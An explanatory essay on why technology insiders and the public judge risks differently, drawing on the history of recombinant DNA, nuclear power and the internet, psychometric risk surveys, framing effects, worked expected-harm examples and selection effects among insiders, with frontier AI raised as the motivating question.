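# Gaps between insiders and the public over the risks of new technologies

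## What the gap is and which technologies have had one

People who build or study a technology often judge its dangers differently from the public, a difference researchers call a perception gap. They may worry less, as most radiation specialists do about nuclear power, or more, as network engineers did about computer break-ins long before most households owned a computer. Perception gaps have appeared over recombinant DNA, nuclear power and the internet. People now ask whether one exists over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and if so, which group worries more.

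### Hazard, risk and perceived risk

OPSS, the British product-safety regulator, defines a hazard as "a potential source of harm", and risk as a function of how bad the hazard is and how likely it is to cause harm. The European Food Safety Authority's *Hazard vs. Risk* illustrates the difference with a thunderstorm. Lightning is a hazard, and standing under a tree during the storm is a risk. Perceived risk is how dangerous a person judges something to be, regardless of the statistics. Someone who runs under the tree to keep dry perceives a low risk, although the actual risk is high.

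An insider works on a technology and knows facts about it that are not public. An outside expert has training in the field but no access to that private information. The public, in opinion research, means adults in general. Much of the survey evidence compares the public with "experts" as a single group, but insiders and outside experts should be kept separate because private information can change how someone judges a risk. Suppose a groundskeeper at a golf club knows that the lightning rod on a shelter came loose last winter, and the club has told nobody. A meteorologist who has never visited the club may understand storms far better than the groundskeeper and still send golfers into that shelter.

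Specialists do not agree on what "risk" itself means. Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2018), in *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary*, list seven acceptable definitions and remark that a single agreed set is not realistic. They also list several ways to put a number on risk. A common one is expected harm:

expected harm = P(hazard occurs) × P(exposure, if it occurs) × average damage, given both

A machine that kills ten people every year and a plant that has a one in a thousand chance each year of killing ten thousand both have an expected toll of ten deaths a year. An engineer who goes by the average will call them equal, but a neighbour of the plant may well disagree without making any mistake in arithmetic. Aven and colleagues warn that no such number is the risk itself, and that expected harm is informative only for large populations and for individual risk. Some gaps between insiders and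 the public are therefore disagreements about which number to look at, and more facts will not remove them.

### Three technologies

Scientists were the first to worry about recombinant DNA, which they assemble from the genes of different species. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Robert Pollack objected to the biochemist Paul Berg's work before Berg, his colleague, had published his 1972 paper on the technique. Pollack feared that genes from a tumour virus might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories and human intestines. Berg could not rule out a danger to his staff and held off. In July 1974 he and a group of colleagues publicly asked for a moratorium, which lasted until the Asilomar conference of 1975 recommended strict guidelines instead. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025)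 relates that the public outcry and threats of regulation came after Berg had spoken out. Within a few years, experience with engineered genes had persuaded researchers that the dangers were minimal.

Nuclear power plants make electricity from the heat of splitting atoms. The US Congress opened the technology to private companies in 1954, and the few early polls found the public highly favourable, according to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010). The engineers were confident too, but they had worries. In 1957 a General Electric manager told Congress that the company would stop work on a plant already under construction unless the government helped to insure it against accidents. Public anxiety grew out of a separate dispute over radioactive fallout from weapons tests. The first widespread objections to power plants followed in 1963 and 1964, in New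 York City and on the California coast. Support was falling by 1971. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 left the public ambivalent, and after the Chernobyl accident in 1986 a large majority was opposed, according to the American Physical Society's *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*.

The internet grew out of the ARPANET, a research network funded by the US Defense Department. In *The Stockings Were Hung by the Chimney with Care*, Metcalfe (1973) warned fellow network engineers that the ARPANET was easy to break into. People chose passwords such as their own initials, callers could use the dial-in points without identifying themselves, and two high-school students had already obtained a privileged password on one machine. Most later users were undeterred, even after the Morris worm, a program that copied itself across the network in 1988. CBS News' *Home Internet Security Is Woeful*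 describes a 2004 study in which 77% of 326 American adults said in a telephone poll that they were safe from online threats. Technicians then visited their homes and found spyware, software that secretly monitors its user, on 80% of the computers.

That last study is one of the few that compared perceived risk with a physical inspection. Pew Research Center (2005) adds that 53% of the respondents said they had spyware or adware. If both percentages cover the same people, at least three in ten must have said both that they had such software and that they were safe. They knew about the hazard but did not see much of a risk. They may not have been entirely wrong, since a program that serves unwanted advertisements is much less serious than a stolen bank account. The sponsors were America Online, which was advertising its security that same month, and an alliance whose backers included Cisco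 and Microsoft, so they stood to benefit from a frightening result. The finding that two-thirds of the users had no firewall is harder to dismiss.

### Who worries more, and about what

The public can worry more than experts about one hazard and less about another, even within a single subject. *The perception gap*, by the psychologist Slovic (2012), reports that members of the public rate nuclear power and nuclear waste as high risks, and rate medical X-rays and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, much lower. Most radiation experts rate nuclear power and waste lower than the public does, and X-rays and radon higher. Slovic attributes the pattern partly to trust in whoever manages the technology and partly to the benefits people can see for themselves, and doubts that the experts' greater knowledge explains it in any simple way.

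Insiders can also know about a risk and keep quiet. A survey will not detect this, because the public hasn't heard about the risk and the insiders' public statements are reassuring. The clearest example comes from the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. A large reactor depends on an emergency system that floods the core with water if a cooling pipe breaks. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested the idea on a small, electrically heated model. Steam pressure held the water back, and about 90% of it ran out through the break without reaching the core. Walker and Wellock describe how the Commission tried to keep the results from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. At the time, utilities were pressing for faster licences, and the Commission's chairman was seeking President Nixon's support for a new type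 of reactor.

These officials had a new and serious uncertainty about the methods used to predict an accident, but it would be too simple to say that they knew the plants were unsafe and hid it. The model core was 9 inches long, while a real one was 144 inches, and the Commission's staff expected to resolve the technical problem soon. The public went on judging the risk without knowing about this uncertainty.

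In other cases both sides worry, but about different harms. Around 1990 the US Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board had 39 scientists and other experts compare environmental risks, and they concluded that the public and the professionals disagreed about which were most serious. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Muddling Through*, the professionals stressed global warming and the ozone layer, while the public worried about hazardous waste dumps and polluted groundwater.

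In polls, the gap between scientists and the public varies from one risk to another. *Comparing perceptions of risk* includes a table that sets the scientists' priorities beside opinion surveys. In one of these, an American poll from March 1990, 60% called damage to the ozone layer very serious. The same share said this of oil spills, which the scientists did not treat as a priority. The differences were sharper for other risks. Only 17% called radon very serious and 22% indoor air pollution, though both were on the scientists' list, compared with 66% for hazardous waste sites. A single question about how much people worry about the environment would not have shown these differences.

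### Convergence and settlement

Disputes of this kind can end in two ways. In convergence, the two sides' judgements of the risk move closer together. In settlement, both sides accept a rule or decision although their judgements still differ. The philosopher Tom Beauchamp made a related distinction in *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987), noting that "closure" covers both controversies that reach a final resolution and those that stop short of resolution or truth.

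The dispute over warm water from nuclear plants in the late 1960s is a good example of settlement. The plants took in cooling water from rivers and lakes and returned it 10 to 20 degrees Fahrenheit warmer, and critics feared this would harm fish. Utilities at first refused to pay for cooling towers. Then they found that lawsuits, delays and lost public esteem were worse for them than paying for the towers, and by 1971 most new plants on inland waters included cooling systems. Utility executives could do this without changing their minds about the risk to fish. The controversy died out, but Walker and Wellock judge that it left lasting doubts about the Atomic Energy Commission and helped turn environmentalists from ambivalence about nuclear power to open opposition.

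A concession can also fail to produce either result. In June 1971 the Commission proposed to cut the radioactive releases it allowed from nuclear plants by a factor of about 100, partly to reassure the public. Industry representatives and radiation-protection professionals protested, and many critics doubted that the Commission would enforce the new limits.

Insiders and the public can also agree on the odds and still disagree about whether to take the risk. Aven and colleagues define risk acceptance as an attitude, separate from risk perception. Pollsters often measure acceptance, and readers mistake it for perception. Bisconti (2025), in *2025 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey*, found that 72% of Americans favoured nuclear energy, whereas opinion was about evenly split four decades earlier. This is good evidence that acceptance has grown, but it doesn't show whether the public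 now rates the danger as engineers do, because a person may think a plant is dangerous and still want the electricity.

### Why a gap matters in both directions

When the public worries more than the evidence warrants, society can lose something useful. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) starts from the puzzle that risks technical experts assess as minor often arouse strong public concern and have substantial effects on society and the economy. Public protest played a vital part in ending the first two nuclear projects to meet objections, in 1963 and 1964. Ending them may not have been a loss, because one plant was planned for the middle of New York City and the other for a site close to the San Andreas fault, and even someone who understood reactor physics could object to either site.

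When the public worries too little, a real danger goes unaddressed. If only 17% of people think radon is a very serious risk, few will test their houses for it, and a government that follows public opinion will not press them to. According to The Wilson Quarterly, the public's concerns generally prevail in American environmental policy. The home computer users of 2004 also worried too little and left their machines unprotected.

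Insiders' errors have consequences too. Berg's moratorium slowed recombinant DNA research for a while over dangers that turned out to be minimal, although the National Library of Medicine credits the scientists' caution with doing much to calm the public afterwards. The Atomic Energy Commission erred in the other direction, and its confidence in emergency cooling was based on very little experimental work. So we can't tell who is right from which side is more worried. Specialists were more worried than the public about both recombinant DNA and the internet, but events confirmed their fears only about the internet.

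### The order of work

The measured size of a gap depends heavily on how the questions are worded. In October 1978 the Harris poll found that supporters of nuclear power outnumbered opponents by two to one, but that Americans opposed having a plant in their own community by 56% to 35%. Resources' *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island* reports both results and compares twelve poll questions, in which opposition could shift by 40 percentage points depending on the degree of safety promised in the wording. To measure a gap fairly, pollsters need to ask insiders and the public the same question about the same harm at about the same time.

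The next step is to work out why the two sides disagree. They may have different information, or they may have the same information and differ over which harms count or whom to trust. In *Perception of risk* (1987), his earlier survey of the field, Slovic warned that well-intended policies may fail if policymakers do not understand how people think about risk. For example, accident statistics will not reassure someone whose real objection is that the regulator has hidden things before.

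When the difference does come from private information, the insiders' testimony is worth hearing but still needs checking. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who worked at a laboratory funded by the Atomic Energy Commission, estimated that there would be 17,000 extra cancers a year if everyone in the country received the population dose the commission permitted. Their position gave the claim special credibility, but most radiation-protection authorities thought they had greatly overstated the risk from nuclear plants.

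It makes sense to choose a channel only after that. A channel is any route by which judgements of risk pass between insiders and the public, such as a hearing, a disclosure law or a leak. The Commission eventually held 135 days of public hearings on emergency cooling. Coming after the attempt at secrecy, they exposed divisions among its own experts and further damaged its credibility. The last step is to check the result by asking both sides the original questions again, because a public that has gone quiet may only have stopped paying attention.

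## Measuring the gap and finding what it consists of

To compare insiders with the public, researchers first need a sampling frame for each group, meaning the list or rule they use to select respondents. A survey of "500 experts" is hard to interpret unless readers know whether the experts came from a reactor company's payroll, a professional society or a conference audience. Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues (1991), in *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, used frames that are easy to check. In Colorado and New Mexico, they posted questionnaires to random samples of state legislators and of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the Sierra Club (an environmental group) and business associations, and they telephoned randomly selected households. The AAAS scientists work in every field, so they are outside experts at best, and few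 would know anything private about a waste store. Surveying households by telephone and everyone else on paper might itself produce a small difference.

The two groups also have to answer matching questions. If a pollster asks engineers for the yearly chance that a reactor core will melt, but asks the public whether nuclear power worries them, the answers can't be compared to measure a gap.

### Thirty activities and technologies

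*Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979) is the best-known comparison of lay and expert judgments. The 95 laypeople were 40 people from the League of Women Voters (an American civic organisation), 30 college students and 25 members of the Active Club (a business and professional group). The 15 experts worked on risk assessment professionally and included a lawyer and a geographer. Everyone ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that 200 meant twenty times as risky as the lowest-ranked item.

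A scale like this has no common unit. A League member whose bottom item is vaccination and an expert whose bottom item is skiing both write down 10, but they may have different amounts of risk in mind. A few people also write very large numbers, which can distort an ordinary average. The researchers therefore used the geometric mean, which for scores of 10, 100 and 1,000 is 100, while the ordinary average is 370. They then ranked the results, which makes the groups easier to compare but hides whether neighboring items are almost tied or far apart, so it is best to report both the ranks and the means.

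Some of the ranks appear below, with 1 as the riskiest.

| Activity or technology | League of Women Voters | Students | Active Club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Pesticides | 9 | 4 | 15 | 8 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Police work | 8 | 8 | 7 | 17 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |
| Mountain climbing | 15 | 22 | 12 | 29 |

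The ranks for nuclear power and X-rays fit the pattern that Slovic reported in 2012, but the laypeople also disagreed with each other. The students ranked pesticides 4th, and the Active Club ranked them 15th. A single average for "the public" would have been close to the experts' rank of 8th and would have hidden this disagreement.

A rank correlation measures how alike two orderings are, with 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Across all 30 items, it is 0.82 between the League and the students, and 0.59 between the League and the experts. The experts' ranking therefore differed more from the League's, but the two were still broadly similar. Nuclear power, the widely quoted example, was the item on which the experts and the League differed most, and leaving it out raises their correlation to 0.66.

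The researchers then compared the ratings with the best available estimates of yearly deaths, which existed for 25 of the 30 items. The correlation was 0.92 for the experts, 0.62 for the League, 0.56 for the Active Club and 0.50 for the students. Squaring these correlations shows that yearly deaths account for about 85% of the variation in the experts' average ratings and between 25% and 38% of the variation in the laypeople's. *Rating the Risks* concludes that the experts treated risk as another word for annual deaths. That doesn't make them better judges of danger, because someone who defines risk more broadly will depart from the death statistics even with perfect knowledge of them.

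### Dread and unknown risk

To find out what laypeople meant by risk, the researchers asked all four groups to rate the same 30 items on nine qualitative characteristics, each with a seven-point scale:

- whether people face the risk voluntarily
- whether death follows at once or after a delay
- how well the people exposed understand the risk
- how well science understands it
- how much control people have over it
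- whether it is new or familiar
- whether it kills people one at a time or many at once
- whether people have learned to live with it or dread it
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of every scale. X-rays also expose people to radiation, but respondents considered them more voluntary, more familiar, less catastrophic and less dreaded.

All four groups gave the nine characteristics much the same average ratings. The experts agreed with the students that nuclear power was unfamiliar, dreaded and potentially catastrophic. But the experts' overall risk scores were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics, whereas the laypeople's scores closely tracked their ratings of dread and the likelihood of death. Much of the disagreement was about whether these characteristics should count towards a technology's risk.

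The nine scales overlap. People who call a risk voluntary tend to call it controllable and well understood too. Factor analysis is a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions that could produce such overlaps. With two factors, it treats each average rating as a weighted sum:

rating of hazard h on scale j ≈ (a_j × D_h) + (b_j × U_h)

Here D_h and U_h are the hazard's positions on the two factors, and a_j and b_j are the weights that link each scale to those factors. The computer estimates all four from the ratings, and the researchers name each factor after the scales with the largest weights. They called D dread risk and U unknown risk.

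Later studies used longer lists of hazards and up to 18 characteristics. In these studies, hazards score high on dread risk when people judge them uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, involuntary, unfairly distributed and dangerous to future generations. They score high on unknown risk when people judge them new, invisible, delayed in their effects and poorly understood by science or by those exposed. Reactor accidents and recombinant DNA are high on both factors, and bicycles are low on both. Microwave ovens are high only on unknown risk, and nerve gas only on dread risk. Several studies also found a third factor, which reflects how many people the hazard reaches.

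Dread predicts laypeople's views of a hazard much better than unknown risk does. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, report that the higher a hazard's dread score, the riskier laypeople think it is and the more strictly they want the government to regulate it. Unknown risk correlates only weakly with perceived overall riskiness, but both factors help to predict an accident's signal value, which is how much people learn from it about the chance of similar or worse accidents.

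### The same yearly toll and a different disaster

The League members and students rated nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 items but estimated that it caused the fewest deaths in an average year. If they had used the experts' definition of risk, they would have ranked it last. They already believed that nuclear power killed very few people, so telling them this would have achieved nothing.

The researchers had also asked how many times deadlier a disastrous year would be than an average one. Multiplying each person's answer by their estimate for an average year gives the number of deaths they expected in a disastrous year. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths if next year were disastrous for nuclear power, and over a quarter expected 100,000 or more. The US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths. The comparison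 is inexact because prompt deaths exclude cancers that appear years later, which some respondents may have counted. The difference is still very large, and a question about average years would have missed it.

According to *Rating the Risks*, this disaster potential explains much or all of the gap between nuclear power's perceived risk and its expected deaths. Disaster potential mattered little for most of the other 29 items, so other characteristics had to explain laypeople's ratings of them. Slovic and colleagues add that opponents of nuclear power saw little benefit in it. Most regarded it as a supplement to energy sources that were already adequate, so they could have opposed it even if they had thought it much less dangerous.

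### Nuclear power with its name hidden

It is hard to separate people's estimates of disaster risk from nuclear power's bad reputation in a questionnaire, because the words "nuclear power" bring both to mind. *Limits to deployment of nuclear power for decarbonization* (Abdulla, Vaishnav and colleagues, 2019) separated them in an experiment that asked 1,226 Americans to choose a mix of power sources for the United States. The mix was for 2050, according to Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power*. It had to meet all of the country's electricity demand and halve the power sector's carbon emissions, using wind, solar, nuclear, natural gas, and coal with and without carbon capture.

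All respondents saw figures for each technology's actuarial risk, which is the risk implied by accident statistics and models, and half also saw the technologies' names. Those who saw the names made nuclear power's share of the electricity mix 6.6 percentage points smaller. Abdulla and colleagues estimate that dread leads people to choose 40% less nuclear generation in 2050 than they otherwise would. In slides about the experiment, Abdulla (2018) points out that hiding the name did not hide the catastrophic risk, and that the extra nuclear power would require more than 40 plants beyond the 99 then operating.

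So at least some of the opposition does not come from the risk figures, even when these include catastrophes. Dread may not explain all of this opposition. The word "nuclear" also reminds people of radioactive waste, high building costs and nuclear weapons, and some may object to these calmly. Others may have disbelieved the figures once they saw which industry was involved. The experiment can't distinguish a person who mentally multiplies a low accident rate by ten from one who accepts the rate and hates the technology anyway. Researchers could find out by asking respondents afterwards what risk they thought each source carried.

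### Splitting a gap into its parts

A worked example shows how many different disagreements can lead to the same "no". Decision theorists usually calculate the expected utility of a choice by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Slovic and colleagues use the example of a traveller deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of sun is 60%. Taking it has a value of 1 in any weather. Leaving it has a value of 2 in sun, when the traveller is dry and unburdened, and 0 in rain. The expected utility of leaving it is (0.6 × 2) + (0.4 × 0) = 1.2, which is more than 1, so the traveller leaves the umbrella at home.

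The same method works for a proposed nuclear plant:

score = (b × B) − (r × R) − (c × p × N)

B is the number of deaths the plant prevents each year by replacing a coal plant, R is the number it causes each year in normal operation, p is the yearly chance of a major accident, and N is the number of people such an accident would kill. The weights b, r and c measure how much each kind of death matters to the person judging. A positive score means the plant is worth building.

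Suppose an engineer and a neighbour agree that B is 10, R is 1, p is 1 in 10,000 and N is 10,000. Accidents would then cause one death a year on average. The engineer counts every death equally, with all three weights at 1, and gets 10 − 1 − 1 = +8. The neighbour gives a death in a catastrophe 20 times the weight of any other, perhaps because a catastrophe would also destroy the town, and gets 10 − 1 − 20 = −11.

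They have the same facts and opposite verdicts. The neighbour could also have reached a negative score by disagreeing about any one of the facts, with all the weights left at 1:

| What the neighbour sees differently | Neighbour's figure | Score | What might change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 in 1,000 a year | 10 − 1 − 10 = −1 | Accident records and engineering tests |
| Severity | 100,000 deaths | 10 − 1 − 10 = −1 | Studies of how fallout would spread |
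| Benefit | 1 death prevented a year | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | Evidence about what the plant would replace |
| Weight on catastrophe | 20 instead of 1 | 10 − 1 − 20 = −11 | An argument about values, or a safer plant |

Facts can still matter when people differ over values, as they do in the last row. If the engineers could show that the chance of an accident was below about 1 in 22,000 a year, the neighbour's score would turn positive with the weight still at 20. Repeating the agreed figure more clearly would not help; they would have to build a safer plant, or prove that this one was safer than both sides had thought.

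Most real disagreements involve several differences at once, and then there is no unique way to divide the gap among them. Suppose a neighbour puts the chance of an accident at 1 in 2,000 and gives catastrophic deaths a weight of 4. The score is 10 − 1 − (4 × 5) = −11, which is 19 points below the engineer's. Starting from the engineer's figures, changing the probability first lowers the score by 4 points, and changing the weight then lowers it by another 15. If the weight changes first, it lowers the score by only 3 points, and the probability lowers it by 16. The split depends on the order because the two are multiplied together, so anyone who says a gap is "80% misinformation" has chosen an order without saying so. Either change alone would still be enough to change this neighbour's mind, since the score would be +5 with the engineer's probability and +4 with the engineer's weight.

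A survey can ask people directly for their estimates of probability, severity and benefit, but the weights they give to these are harder to measure. Cole and Withey (1981) found no data on how heavily perceived risk counts in personal decisions, and they thought it premature to set thresholds of socially acceptable risk. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, describes an attempt by Fischhoff and two other researchers to make the weights explicit. Their index for energy technologies adds up deaths among the public, deaths among workers, illness, unknown risk and dread, each multiplied by a weight that the user must choose. Which technology came out as riskier depended on the weights. They did not see this as a defect, because they considered the definition of risk a political choice and thought scientists have no special insight into what a society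 should value.

People may not have stable weights to measure. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, which Slovic and colleagues recount, students chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most students (72%) chose the certain option. Another group read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die for certain, and under the other, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. In this group, 78% chose the gamble. A survey of physicians gave very similar results. Anyone measuring the weight people put on catastrophe should therefore ask in at least two ways, and treat the result as a settled value only if the answers agree.

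### How measurement goes wrong

The answer format alone can change a risk estimate more than any real difference between two groups. A survey published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2023 asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100. When respondents answered with a percentage, the median was 5%, or 1 in 20. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with the odds of events such as a lightning strike as examples, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

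Both the format and the examples changed there, so it isn't clear which mattered more. Percentages make tiny probabilities awkward to write down, and 1% may seem like the smallest reasonable answer, but a list of rare events could also pull answers towards very small numbers. Either way, a researcher could create a gap in whichever direction they wanted by giving experts one form and the public the other.

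Less exotic risks have the same problem. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which people estimated the deadliness of various illnesses and accidents in one of four mathematically equivalent ways. The results below are all converted to deaths per 100,000 people affected.

| Condition | Asked for the death rate | Asked how many died | Asked how many survive per death | Asked how many survived | Actual rate |
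|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 393 | 6 | 26 | 511 | 1 |
| Diabetes | 487 | 101 | 52 | 5,666 | 800 |
| Strokes | 11,011 | 4,648 | 181 | 24,758 | 11,765 |
| Cancer | 10,889 | 10,475 | 160 | 21,749 | 37,500 |

The respondents' estimate for diabetes was too low in three formats and seven times too high in the fourth, so whether they "overestimate diabetes" depends on how they answered. Their ranking of the conditions was much more stable. In every format, they placed strokes, cancer and heart attacks among the four deadliest of the 13 conditions in the full experiment. This stability is the best practical argument for comparing ranks.

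*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) found that people overestimate the frequency of rare causes of death and underestimate common ones. Their estimates also depended on what they were told first. The researchers told some participants that motor accidents killed about 50,000 Americans a year, and told others that electrocution killed 1,000. Both figures were accurate, but the smaller one lowered most of the other estimates, in some cases by a factor of five.

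The direction of a gap can even depend on which question people are asked about a risk. Slovic and colleagues report a study in which people read one of two leaflets for the same contraceptive pill, one written for doctors and one for patients. Readers of the patients' leaflet thought the pill multiplied the risk of death from blood clots by 5.1, while readers of the doctors' leaflet thought it multiplied the risk by 2.5. But readers of the patients' leaflet put the overall death rate at 1 in 40,000, lower than the 1 in 2,000 that readers of the doctors' leaflet estimated.

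Small expert samples are a simpler problem. If half of a random sample of 15 experts agree with a statement, the margin of error is about 25 percentage points either way. For 95 laypeople, it is about 10 points. These margins account only for chance in random sampling, and no formula corrects for an unrepresentative choice of experts.

Experts' estimates can also be wrong, so a survey that treats them as the true values will count the experts' errors as the public's. Slovic and colleagues describe an exercise in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges contained it. If the engineers had judged their own uncertainty correctly and independently, the odds against all seven missing would have been 127 to 1.

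### Is the difference real, and do these factors explain it?

In *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (2001), the psychologists Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed nine studies and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. The early studies had methodological weaknesses. In the more recent ones, the experts and the public differed in social and demographic characteristics that are related to how people judge risk. If most of the experts are well-paid men and most of the public sample are not, differences in income and sex might produce a gap that looks like the effect of expertise.

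This is a serious criticism of the 1979 study. Its 15 experts came from different professions and rated 30 items, most of which could not have been their speciality. They were not nuclear insiders, so the study is weak evidence about how reactor engineers see reactors, though people often cite it for that. In the study's defence, the difference over nuclear power was very large, with the experts ranking its risk 12 places lower than even the Active Club did. Finding little evidence for a difference is also not the same as finding none. But neither point deals with the demographic problem. To solve that, researchers would have to recruit specialists in the technology itself and compare them with laypeople of similar age, sex, income and education.

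In *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000), the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that the factors explain only about a fifth of the variation in how individuals perceive risk, and that the impressive results come from analysing averages. Averaging 95 people's ratings cancels out their personal differences and leaves 30 points, one for each hazard. In the original data, dread, the severity of a mishap and the estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years together predicted the average risk ratings of the League and the students with a correlation of 0.95. That explains why people in general fear reactors more than bicycles, but to explain a gap over nuclear power, it is more useful to know why some people fear reactors more than others do.

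Slovic and colleagues had run this test on their own 95 laypeople, taking one hazard at a time. Six of the nine characteristics had practically no correlation with perceived risk. Catastrophic potential had an average correlation of 0.11. For nuclear power the correlation was in the 0.30s, but even that accounts for only 9% to 15% of the variation. Dread had slightly stronger correlations, at 0.20 or more for 13 of the 30 hazards. Slovic and colleagues called this modest support for the theory, and Sjöberg's criticism looks largely correct on these figures.

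There are some technical reasons to expect low numbers. One person's ratings contain careless answers that an average would smooth out. And if nearly everyone in a sample dreads nuclear power, dread cannot explain why some of them rate it as riskier than others do. A study by Gardner and colleagues avoided this second problem by recruiting 367 people with very different opinions, including Sierra Club members, carwash attendants and nuclear engineers. It found many of the same relationships across individuals that earlier studies had found across hazards. So the factors can help explain disagreements between people whose opinions are far apart, which are the disagreements that matter here, but they leave much unexplained.

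The factors also depend on what researchers ask. When Eric Johnson and Tversky asked people directly which hazards were similar, people placed murder close to war and terrorism, although its ratings on the usual characteristics were very different. Slovic and colleagues accept that there is no universal map of how people see risk. Dread and unknown risk are useful summaries of answers to a particular set of questions, rather than two separate mental faculties.

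Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argued instead that people tend to accept claims about risk that fit their cultural worldview, meaning their preferences about hierarchy, equality and individual freedom. Someone who admires business and distrusts regulation, for example, will find it easier to believe that an industry is safe. Kahan, Slovic and others tested this on 1,540 American adults in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* (2012). The people who knew the most science and were best with numbers were the most divided along cultural lines, though they should have agreed with each other most if disagreement came from ignorance.

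This makes the table of disagreements above harder to use. A neighbour may report a high probability of an accident because they already dislike the industry, in which case new accident records will not change their estimate much. However, worldviews only partly predict individual judgements, and Sjöberg thought they explained even less than the psychometric factors did. Worldviews also don't rule out dread as an explanation, since they may influence which technologies a person comes to dread.

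Kahan's argument also applies to experts. If people who dislike nuclear power rarely become nuclear engineers, some of the gap between engineers and the public existed before anyone's training began. A survey could test this by measuring worldviews in both groups and comparing engineers with members of the public who share their worldviews. If most of the gap disappeared, it would be hard to attribute the rest to what the engineers know.

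## How much weight an insider's warning deserves

If engineers judge a risk differently because they know something the public doesn't, the public has a reason to move towards their view. This argument for deference assumes that insiders know more about the danger, that they report it honestly, and that the public can recognise an honest report. Anyone who accepts all three assumptions should move their estimate most of the way to the insiders', whether the insiders are alarmed or calm. If any assumption is false, the insiders may still be right, but the public can no longer rely on their word alone.

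### What insiders know

Insiders usually know more than the public. An operator has seen near misses that were never in the news, and a designer knows which calculations rest on guesses. But the chance of a disaster may depend on parts of the system they have never worked on, or on events that have never happened. The seven engineers all misjudged the embankment even though they knew a great deal about clay.

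The people closest to a technology may also be less sure of it than others are. In *The Certainty Trough*, the sociologist MacKenzie (1998) described a pattern in which the makers of a technology are often uncertain about it, committed users one step away are more confident because they rely on the results without seeing how the makers got them, and opponents are very uncertain. The trough is the dip in the middle when uncertainty is plotted against distance from the work. MacKenzie called it an oversimplification to think that those who know a technology best trust it most and that ignorant outsiders fear it.

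MacKenzie drew on several studies, including his own history of nuclear missile guidance. The blog post *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007) summarises the missile case. The people who produced the accuracy figures were often less sure of them than those who relied on them indirectly. Supporters of bombers, such as the 1964 presidential candidate Barry Goldwater, doubted the missiles' accuracy much more than either group. The dispute over emergency cooling also fits the pattern, since the researchers in Idaho had watched the water run out of their model while officials went on reassuring Congress.

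The blog post also objects that the graph's horizontal axis mixes two things. Goldwater was politically far from the missiles, and people's views of missile accuracy depended partly on their branch of the military. The makers' certainty may also depend on more than distance. *Representing Time*, a study of experts at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, argues that their certainty has weakened since the era of designing and testing weapons ended. They were still the people closest to the weapons, so the loss of testing probably affected their certainty more than distance did.

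Survey evidence for the trough is thin. Jenkins-Smith and colleagues asked respondents how certain they were of their beliefs about the risks of nuclear and chemical waste. Among Sierra Club members, 48% were very certain, compared with 34% of scientists, 33% of the public and 19% of business association members. If the businesspeople count as committed users, they should have been the most certain. But 80% of the scientists said they always or often questioned the information they received about these risks, compared with 54% of the public, which fits MacKenzie's idea better. Neither result is a proper test, because few of these scientists had built a waste store, and a person can be very certain either that waste is dangerous or that it is safe.

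O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in 2024 and concluded that those closest to the technology are more uncertain about it (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). They did not measure how certainty changes with distance from the technology, so their conclusion is more an interpretation than a finding.

Where the trough does exist, it is a reason to give more weight to the people who do the work than to their managers and customers. It doesn't show whether the risk is higher or lower than believed, because an engineer who is unsure of a safety calculation may think that it overstates the danger.

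### What bends their testimony

People who dislike a technology from the start tend not to work on it, and many who turn against it later leave, so the insiders available to ask are a selected group. Suppose a firm has 100 engineers, 30 of whom are seriously worried. Over a few years, half of the worried engineers resign, and so do a tenth of the others. A survey of the remaining staff will find that 19% are worried, while a journalist who interviews the former staff will find that 68% are. Neither figure is close to the original 30%, even though nobody has lied or changed their mind.

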